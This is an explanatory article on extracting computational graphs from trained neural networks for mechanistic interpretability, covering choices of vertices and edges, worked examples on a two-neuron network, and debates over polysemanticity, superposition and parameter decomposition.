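# Extracting computational graphs from trained neural networks

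## What it means to turn a neural network into a graph

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Training sets these values through repeated small corrections on examples, and nobody writes down what each one is for. Extracting a computational graph means redrawing the trained network as parts and the connections between them, which people can study more easily than the raw numbers. Researchers do this to find the parts behind a particular behaviour, to compare networks, or to predict how well a network will perform. Engineers do it to run the network. Much of the research belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations.

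### The parts of a network

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, usually adds a constant called a bias, and puts the total through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. The fixed function is often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 as exciting later neurons through positive weights and inhibiting them through negative ones. Weights stay the same after training, whereas activations change with every input, and much of the confusion about network graphs comes from mixing the two up.

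A layer is a group of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) consists of several layers stacked so that every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next.

Image networks often use convolution instead. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and applies the same weights at each position. The resulting map of activations is called a channel, and is in effect one detector applied everywhere in the image. Where InceptionV1 uses a five-by-five filter, 25 weights link one channel to another, so the connection between two channels is a small table of numbers rather than a single number.

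Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the sequence of these vectors the residual stream. The stream is a running sum, because each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's, and MLP layers transform each token's vector separately.

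Because everything goes into one sum, a component in layer 20 can directly use what a component in layer 3 added. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why the network as a whole is still non-linear. Adding a vector to the stream halfway up changes the input to every later layer, so the later terms of the sum change too, in non-linear ways.

### The vocabulary of graphs

A graph is a set V of vertices and a set E of edges, each joining two vertices. In a directed graph, every edge runs from one vertex to another, and in a weighted graph, every edge has a number. A path follows edges from vertex to vertex. A directed graph is acyclic if no path leads back to its starting vertex. A subgraph keeps some of the vertices and some of the edges between them.

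These definitions fit ordinary networks closely. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) defines a network's architecture as a directed acyclic graph of neurons. Vertices with no incoming edges are inputs, vertices with no outgoing edges are outputs, and the rest are hidden neurons. The graph, activation function, weights and biases together determine the function the network computes.

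The graph also removes the arbitrary order in which weight matrices list neurons. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the matrices but not the network's behavior. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) point out in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* that this swap only relabels the graph's vertices.

### A network small enough to draw

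The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2; two hidden ReLU neurons, h1 and h2; and two outputs, y1 and y2, which are plain weighted sums. It has no biases. The straight connections have weight 1 and the crossing connections have weight 0.1.

| Edge | Weight | Source activation × weight, for input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 → h2 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 → h2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x2 → h1 | 0.1 | 0 |
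| h1 → y1 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 → y2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| h1 → y2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| h2 → y1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 the calculation goes:

- h1 = ReLU(1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 1
- h2 = ReLU(0.1 × 1 + 1 × 0) = 0.1
- y1 = 1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.01
- y2 = 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.2

The ReLU has no effect here because both sums are positive. For the input (1, −1), h1 = 0.9, but the sum arriving at h2 is −0.9, so the ReLU sets h2 to 0 and both edges out of h2 carry 0. The outputs are y1 = 0.9 and y2 = 0.09.

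### Four things called a computational graph

Software engineers use the term for what is best called the operator graph. In ONNX, for example, an open format for moving models between programs, each vertex is a call to an operator, such as a matrix multiplication, and an edge connects two vertices when the output of one is an input to the other. The graph must contain no cycles. The small network becomes three vertices in a row: a matrix multiplication, a ReLU, and another matrix multiplication. Its eight weights are stored in two tables, and the graph does not distinguish straight connections from crossing ones.

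An operator graph specifies which operations to carry out and in what order. It reveals almost nothing about what the network learned, since an untrained copy has the same graph with different constants. The graph's level of detail can also vary. PyTorch's *torch.export* (2025), which records a model's operations as a graph, can express them using a set of roughly 3,000, 2,000 or 180 operators. The efficient form is usually not the readable one. Elhage and colleagues make attention heads easier to study by multiplying certain weight matrices together in advance, but they note that running a model that way would be horribly inefficient.

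In the weight graph, by contrast, the learned numbers are the edges. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats neurons as vertices and joins neurons in adjacent layers with undirected edges, each weighted by the absolute value of the connection between them. For convolutional networks, it treats channels as vertices and sums the absolute values in the slice of filter that links two channels. The small network gives six vertices and eight edges, and the graph is the same for every input because it is built without data. Researchers can use such a graph to study how training arranged the strong and weak connections, for instance whether neurons fall into groups.

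Terminology is unsettled. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) reserves "computation graph" for a graph of individual neurons with weights on the edges. This graph can be wasteful. A single two-by-two filter, moved in steps of two over a four-by-four image, has 4 weights but produces 16 edges, because each weight is applied at four positions. The paper's alternative, the parameter graph, has one vertex per channel and one edge per weight. Both are graphs of the weights, but the computation graph is larger by a factor that grows with the image.

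Olah and colleagues introduced the word "circuit" for small groups of features and the weights between them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a circuit C as a subgraph of the network's graph G whose components supposedly drive the model's behaviour on some task. Unlike a weight graph, a circuit therefore has to be defined relative to a behaviour and a set of inputs that bring it out.

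*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) studies how the language model GPT-2 Small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The paper's algorithm kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges for this task. In the small network, x1 → h1 → y1 is an obvious candidate circuit for the behaviour "y1 follows x1". Deleting every other edge changes y1 from 1.01 to 1 for the input (1, 0).

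An attribution graph is narrower still, covering one output on one input. Researchers use it to investigate what led the model to that output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for language models in *Circuit Tracing*. Most of their vertices are features, which a second model called a transcoder learns from the network's activity. The weight of an edge is the activation of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection. The last column of the table applies the same rule to plain neurons. The two edges into y2 contribute 0.1 each, which adds up to y2's value of 0.2.

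The table's two number columns show how much the weight graph and the attribution graph can differ. The weight on h2 → y2 is ten times as large as the weight on h1 → y2, but on the input (1, 0) the two edges contribute equally because h1 is ten times as active as h2. If the input changes to (1, −1), the contribution of h2 → y2 drops to zero, although the weights stay the same.

### Why the complete graph does not explain the network

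A complete weight graph with its biases contains everything needed to reproduce the network's outputs, but for a real model it is nearly useless as an explanation. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) draws ResNet-18, a modest image classifier, with one vertex per channel, which produces 10,125 vertices and 1,405,184 edges. Merging each layer into a single vertex reduces this to 43 vertices and 50 edges. A person can read the smaller graph, but its connections show only the architecture, which is the same for every ResNet-18 regardless of training data.

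Size is only part of what makes these graphs hard to understand. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares a network's weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program, which are complete and exact but make it very hard to tell what the program is for. The small network has the same problem with only eight numbers. A person might summarize it as two parallel channels with a slight leak between them. That summary is an explanation of sorts, because it is shorter than the edge list and correctly suggests that swapping the two inputs will swap the two outputs. But the table doesn't contain the summary, so a person has to infer it from the numbers.

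Experiments on the graph do not automatically show what a node does either. Setting h2 to zero on the input (1, 0) lowers y2 from 0.2 to 0.1, which shows that h2 affects y2 but not what h2 does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and argue that researchers need separate evidence for causal role.

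### Three decisions

Anyone who extracts a graph has to decide what the vertices are, what the edges measure and what to leave out.

Neurons may not be the right vertices, even though they seem the natural choice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers, partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Even the small network can be drawn with different vertices, by replacing h1 and h2 with their sum and difference and doing the same for the inputs and outputs. As long as neither hidden neuron's incoming sum is negative, the output sum is 1.21 times the input sum, and the output difference is 0.81 times the input difference. (For (1, 0), the outputs add up to 1.21 and differ by 0.81.) The new graph therefore has no crossing connections, though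 the network is the same. This graph fails on (1, −1), where the ReLU sets a negative incoming sum to zero, so the inputs sum to 0 but the hidden activations sum to 0.9. Failures like this are a reason to follow Hu and colleagues' advice to treat the chosen unit as a hypothesis.

Defining the edges involves just as much choice. Researchers must decide which vertices to join, as well as whether an edge represents a weight or a contribution on one input. Conmy and colleagues point out that the edges must be faithful to the model's computation, but that this requirement doesn't fully determine which edges to draw. In transformers, many researchers draw an edge from each component to every later one because they all share the residual stream, even though the software stores only the running total of their outputs.

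A simpler graph has to leave something out. Deleting the four crossing edges from the small network changes y1 by about one percent on the input (1, 0), but reduces y2 from 0.2 to zero. Whether that is a good simplification depends on which output the researcher wants to understand. Published methods also leave things out, sometimes before any pruning starts. The weight graph of Filan and colleagues omits biases. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed, so their graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Their graphs can still have millions of edges for a short prompt. Pruning at the default settings typically cuts the number of vertices tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

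## Choosing the vertices: neurons, channels, attention heads, features or parts of the weights

A vertex can stand for any part of a network whose contribution researchers can compute on its own, so one model yields many different graphs. The choice matters because a vertex that combines unrelated roles creates false paths. Suppose a neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, receives input from whisker detectors, and sends output to a detector for whole cars. The graph then contains a path from whiskers to cars, even if the network never misclassifies a cat as a car. Dividing the network more finely can remove such paths, but it produces more vertices and far more edges, and it may split one role across many vertices.

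### Layers, heads, channels, neurons and features

A whole layer is the coarsest vertex in common use. It merges everything the layer computes on any input, so the 43-vertex drawing of ResNet-18 shows only the architecture.

A transformer layer consists of several attention heads and one MLP block. The tokens' vectors form the rows of a matrix X. An attention head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O (for queries, keys, values and output). The head computes a score for every pair of tokens, given by (XW_Q)(XW_K)ᵀ up to a scaling constant, and turns each row of scores into proportions that add up to one. If A is the resulting matrix, the head adds AXW_VW_O to the residual stream. So A determines which tokens the head copies information from, and W_VW_O determines what information it copies. Using one vertex for the whole head merges these two computations. Conmy and colleagues keep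 them partly separate by giving each head three kinds of incoming edge, for queries, keys and values.

An MLP block multiplies a token's vector by a matrix of input weights, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a matrix of output weights. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron as one unit of the intermediate layer, with its activation measured after the non-linear function. Neuron i has a fixed input vector rᵢ and a fixed output vector wᵢ. For a token's vector x, its activation is aᵢ = σ(rᵢ·x + bᵢ), where σ is the non-linear function and bᵢ the bias. The block outputs the sum of all the aᵢwᵢ plus a constant, so splitting it into neurons is exact. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat a neuron as one fixed vector that the context switches on.

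In many newer models, including Qwen, each neuron has two input vectors. The neuron passes one of the two readings through the non-linear function, then multiplies the result by the other reading. The activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and a negative activation reverses the vector that the neuron adds. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles.

A convolutional channel merges all the neurons that share a filter. A channel with a 14 by 14 activation map becomes one vertex covering 196 neurons, each of which responds to a different patch of the image. When researchers also reduce the filter to a single number, as Filan and colleagues do, the graph can show that wheel detectors feed into a car detector but not that the wheels have to be at the bottom. An MLP neuron in a transformer resembles a channel because it operates at every token, but attribution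 graphs give it a separate vertex for each token.

A feature is a direction in activation space. A second model learns these directions and approximates the activation vector h as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the dⱼ are the directions and only a few of the strengths fⱼ are nonzero on any input. Replacing neurons with features as vertices both merges and splits neurons, because one feature can combine many neurons and one neuron can contribute to many features. The sum rarely equals h exactly, and the researcher decides in advance how many directions the second model may use.

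### The count for GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) gives the model's width as 768 numbers per token and the hidden layer of each MLP as four times that, or 3,072 neurons. Across the 12 layers, that makes 36,864 MLP neurons.

Because all layers share the residual stream, any neuron can directly influence any neuron in a later layer. Twelve layers form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and each pair of layers contains 3,072² = 9,437,184 pairs of neurons, so there are 622,854,144 possible direct connections between neurons.

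| Vertex | Vertices in GPT-2 small | Pairs in which one can feed the other |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 12 | 66 |
| Attention head or MLP block | 156 | 11,298 |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | about 623 million |
| Feature (24,576 per MLP block) | 294,912 | about 40 billion |

Splitting every vertex into k pieces multiplies the number of vertices by k and the number of possible edges by k². Going from blocks to neurons multiplies the vertices by about three thousand and the possible edges by more than nine million. The last row uses the size that *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* gives for sparse replacement layers in GPT-2, about 32 times the model's width. This gives eight times as many vertices as neurons, and 64 times as many possible edges.

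The number of edges also depends on how an edge is defined. Giving each head three kinds of incoming edge, and adding a vertex each for the model's input and output, raises the count from 11,298 to 32,491. This is consistent with the 32,000 edges that Conmy and colleagues started with.

Few of the 623 million connections are exactly zero, because the direct connection between two neurons is the dot product of the earlier one's output vector with the later one's input vector. Two learned vectors of 768 numbers are almost never at exact right angles. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even parts that are never active together can have a strong direct connection. They call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. A graph for a single input is smaller because most neurons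 or features are nearly inactive on that input.

### The argument for features

Given how much larger a feature graph can be, researchers needed a reason to leave neurons behind. The usual argument goes like this:

1. Many neurons are polysemantic, so a graph of neurons mixes unrelated computations.
2. Superposition explains the mixing. The network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and each concept is a direction spread over many of them.
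3. A second model therefore has to find those directions before anyone can draw a readable graph.

Superposition works because concepts seldom occur together. For example, two neurons whose activations may be negative can represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The next layer measures how strongly each concept is present by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction and applying a ReLU. When only the first concept is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU correctly turns into 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the next layer recovers both at half strength. If all three occur together, the activations add up to zero and the next layer detects none of them. These errors, called interference, matter little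 if most inputs contain only one of the concepts. A layer with thousands of neurons also has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, which keeps the interference between any two concepts small.

Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The first changes its activation for all three concepts and the second for two of them. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't necessarily mean that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Poor training could also cause a neuron to mix concepts.

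### Whether neurons are polysemantic

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, describes a similar neuron in a small language model, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Broader surveys also found that many neurons were hard to interpret. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the Anthropic study of that small model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 points for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

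Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in this October 2026 essay that the field had drawn the wrong conclusion. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of what looks like polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well list two unrelated jobs.

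The 90% figure counts poles, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two legible units, although it would be one vertex in an ordinary neuron graph. The figure also depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and offers the figure only as a rough indication.

In the companion study to the essay, Tigges and colleagues avoid part of the dispute over what counts as one concept. They trace which earlier parts of the network drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, then group these subcircuits into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode, or one mode whose causal effect far outweighs the others. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. A graph could use a separate vertex for each mode of these neurons, which would remove the false path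 from whiskers to cars without adding any new directions.

What activates a neuron can also differ from what the neuron then contributes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is good evidence against mixed outputs, but the inputs can still be mixed, and a graph has to include the incoming edges too.

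### Whether superposition is the cause

*Zoom In* illustrated superposition with a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector appeared to spread into dog neurons in the next layer. The original interpretation was that the network had stored the car feature in neurons that had other functions, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

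Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, with architectural changes that help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Since the retrained network had no more neurons, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the original simply had too few for its concepts.

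Cammarata also compared networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, smaller networks should pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered coarser concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. This is strong evidence against superposition as the explanation in this family of image classifiers. It is weaker evidence about language models, which handle a much wider range of material, and whether a neuron is "easily interpretable" is still a human judgement. Turner and colleagues, writing about language models two months before the essay appeared, took polysemantic neurons as their starting point.

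In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In GPT-2 small, for example, all 36,864 MLP neurons write into the same 768-dimensional residual stream. If Linsefors is right, a researcher could use neurons as vertices and still get many confusing edges, because interference weights would connect even neurons that are easy to interpret.

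### The sparsity experiment

In a widely quoted result, Tigges and colleagues report that ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

This model is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token, while one shared expert processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, describes the design. On each token, the experiment kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, set the others to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged.

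The experiment selected neurons separately at each token rather than deleting a fixed 92% of them, so a neuron that contributes nothing at one token may be among the strongest at the next. The result supports the claim that few of the expert neurons matter at any one token, which helps anyone drawing a graph of one output. Those few may be hard to interpret, because a neuron that is rarely active can still respond to unrelated things.

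inneratom-ai calculates that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%, when the shared expert is counted. A rule that ranks all the active neurons together needs 12% for the same loss.

inneratom-ai then measured 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For graph extraction the absolute number counts for more than the share, and 286,000 vertices form roughly 40 billion pairs.

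When researchers measure an expert's neurons only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert, some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router's sorting. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups made by a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The same check has not yet been run on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token is being processed.

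To test whether neurons are legible, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each one. From a description alone, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. Random text is an easy contrast, so the other two results are stronger evidence. These results apply mainly to strong activations (above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd), which account for most of its influence.

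The choice of text remains a weak point. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is supposed to reveal what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of prompts and documents to inspect matters a great deal. The post calls for tests on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. This is a request for evidence, not a counterexample, but Shone and Dunlap do cite work from 2021 in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. A vertex labelled "Colorado" from its behaviour on ordinary web text could have another role in a gibberish prompt, and the label would then mislead readers in the unfamiliar situations where they most need it.

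### Whether a second model separates the concepts

Someone can accept polysemanticity and superposition and still doubt that learned features are the remedy. Learning features requires a second model, commonly a sparse autoencoder, which is easier to justify if features give much sparser graphs than neurons do. But Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

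A direction also needn't have one fixed meaning for the network, though a feature graph usually gives each vertex a single label. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector, which is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. This single vector steered the model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but produced an unrelated one when added together. Neither should happen if a direction stands for one concept and its length for the concept's intensity. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so they don't show that the directions a dictionary finds in ordinary activations behave this way.

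Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a second model that imitates a network is a different kind of function from the network itself. A transcoder may predict an MLP's output well without identifying which of the MLP's weights produced it, so it is little help to someone who wants to edit those weights or predict the network's behaviour on new kinds of text.

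### Parts of the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. Its basic piece is a rank-one matrix, the product uvᵀ of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ. Given an input x, it outputs u scaled by the dot product vᵀx. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of such pieces in many ways. Splitting an MLP's matrices by neuron is one of these ways, because each row of the input matrix and each column of the output matrix is a rank-one piece.

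The small two-neuron network from earlier shows what has to decide between the alternatives. Its first weight matrix has rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). One decomposition has a piece for each input:

(1, 0.1)ᵀ(1, 0) + (0.1, 1)ᵀ(0, 1)

Another has a piece for the sum of the inputs and one for their difference:

0.55 (1, 1)ᵀ(1, 1) + 0.45 (1, −1)ᵀ(1, −1)

Both decompositions add up to exactly W. If only one input is ever non-zero at a time, the first needs one piece per example and the second needs two. If the inputs are always equal or always opposite, the first needs two and the second needs one. The best decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights, so the argument about which texts to inspect applies here too.

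Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turned the idea into a training procedure (SPD). An earlier method had given every component a full copy of the network's weights, at great cost in memory, and required researchers to guess how many components each input would use. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, and there may be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. For every subcomponent c, a small auxiliary network predicts a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1, meaning how far the subcomponent resists ablation on input x. The procedure draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by

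m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c

An importance of 1 leaves the piece intact, while an importance of 0 allows any amount of ablation. Training simultaneously pushes the pieces to add up to the original weights, the randomly weakened network to give nearly the same output as the original, and the importances to be as small as possible.

The amounts removed are random so that the test can detect pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant in a cruder test. Removing a different amount of each does change the output.

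Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on toy networks with known mechanisms, and it recovered them. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied it to GPT-2 small, using two sentences about the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods, and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two rank-one directions in the first layer's MLP sharply lowered the probability of the correct sport for one athlete and left the other athlete's largely unchanged. When asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still answered "Tiger Woods", so the edit had affected the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse. Two sentences are very little data. Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition covers only a small part of a model, training can create new computations in the unused pieces, and they added a loss term to discourage this.

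Braun and colleagues applied the approach to a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their version, VPD, uses random ablations and adds ablations that an optimizer picks to do as much damage as possible. It split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever used, with an average of 205 in use at each token. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when the unimportant subcomponents were randomly ablated, and to 2.99 when each subcomponent was multiplied by its importance. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.99 after less than a tenth of its training, so the subcomponents marked as important leave out a good deal of what it learned later. Longer searches for damaging ablations also broke the decomposition completely, although Braun and colleagues do not think perfect resistance to such attacks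 is desirable.

The results also count against using attention heads as vertices. In the model's second attention layer, one query subcomponent is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and it interacts with a key subcomponent for the word "it". Most query and key subcomponents have weights in every head of their layer. Braun and colleagues note that this is only weak evidence that a subcomponent is used in every head, but they traced three behaviours in detail and found the computation spread across heads. A graph with one vertex per head would split such a mechanism across several vertices, each of which would also contain parts of other mechanisms.

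The same decomposition gives more support for using MLP neurons as vertices. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, more than the number of subcomponents in use across all its matrices. Linsefors takes the small number of MLP subcomponents as evidence that the neurons are not in superposition, since superposition would require more mechanisms than neurons. That inference depends on VPD having found nearly all the mechanisms, and the loss of 2.99 is a reason to think it missed some.

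## Choosing the edges: weights, correlations, attributions or effects of intervention

After choosing the vertices, a researcher has to decide what an edge measures. It can measure how strong the learned connection is, how closely the two activations vary together, how much one vertex contributed to another on a particular input, or how the output changes when the researcher intervenes on the connection. These measures often give different results, even in a network with eight weights.

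### Four definitions

The simplest edge is the absolute weight, which Filan and colleagues use in their weight graphs. An edge from one neuron to another is |w|, where w is the weight connecting them. An edge between two channels is the L1 norm Σ|Kᵢⱼ| of the slice of filter K that joins them. Filan and colleagues got essentially the same results with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Many image networks have a batch normalisation step between layers, which divides each channel by its typical spread and multiplies it by a learned factor. Filan and colleagues apply the same scaling to the weights.

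A correlation edge is computed from the neurons' activations rather than the network's weights. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ran image classifiers on a validation set and set the edge between each pair of neurons to ρ², where ρ is the Spearman correlation of their activations. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 if both neurons rank the inputs in the same order, even if the relationship between their activations isn't linear. They used activations from before the ReLU, expecting that how far a neuron falls below zero also carries information. The resulting graph is denser than a weight graph because it can connect neurons in layers that aren't adjacent.

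As before, attribution is a × w, where a is the activation of s on a single input. Let z be the sum arriving at t. To find the connection's contribution to an output y several layers later, researchers multiply the attribution by the gradient ∂y/∂z, the rate at which y changes with z, giving a × w × ∂y/∂z.

An intervention edge from s to t is the difference between two runs, y(altered) − y(original), where the altered run changes only what s passes to t. Ablation replaces this signal with zero or an average, while patching replaces it with the activation that s has on a second input.

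| Edge | Needs data | Has a direction | Keeps the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight | No | No | No |
| Squared correlation | Yes, many inputs | No | No |
| Attribution | Yes, one input | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of intervention | Yes, one input, plus a second for patching | Yes | Yes |

A graph of absolute weights omits the sign of each weight, so a neuron that excites a car detector looks the same as one that suppresses it.

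### The four edges on the small network

The next table gives three of these quantities for the second layer of the small network on the input (1, 0). The patched values come from the input (0, 1), on which h1 = 0.1 and h2 = 1.

| Edge | Absolute weight | Attribution | Change when ablated | Change when patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 → y1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| h2 → y1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
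| h1 → y2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| h2 → y2 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.9 |

The last two rows have weights of 0.1 and 1 but the same attribution. Ablation gives the same values as attribution because the outputs are plain sums, so setting a connection to zero removes exactly what it contributed. Patching gives a different result. The two edges contribute equally to y2 being 0.2 on this input, but h2 → y2 accounts for nearly all the difference in y2 between this input and (0, 1).

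Attribution and ablation can also disagree when a neuron is switched off. The input (1, −1) switches h2 off, so the gradient through h2 is zero, and the connection x2 → h2 gets zero attribution for y2. But that connection is suppressing h2. Ablating it raises h2's incoming sum from −0.9 to 0.1, which makes h2 active and raises y2 from 0.09 to 0.19.

Correlation depends heavily on the data. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and positive. Then h1 and h2 are always equal too, and their correlation is 1 although no connection joins them. All six vertices correlate perfectly, so the correlation graph has 15 edges of weight 1, whereas the weight graph has eight edges. If the inputs are instead positive, independent and equally variable, the ordinary correlation between h1 and h2 in the same network falls to about 0.2.

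### Intervening on a vertex or on an edge

Patching a vertex is equivalent to patching every edge that leaves it (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024), so it doesn't measure the effect of any single edge. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains this with three vertices, where A feeds B and C, and C also feeds B. Changing A and observing B gives the total effect, including the route through C. Changing only the value that A passes to B gives the direct effect.

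In a transformer there are many routes like the one through C, because every component between two vertices can read the residual stream and write to it. *AtP* (2024) therefore defines the direct effect by holding all the components in between fixed while the change travels along the stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, used a version of this called path patching:

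1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head set to its output on the new prompt and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Save what the receiving component would take in.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved value.

This procedure freezes the heads but not the MLPs, so an edge between two heads also includes any routes through the MLPs between them.

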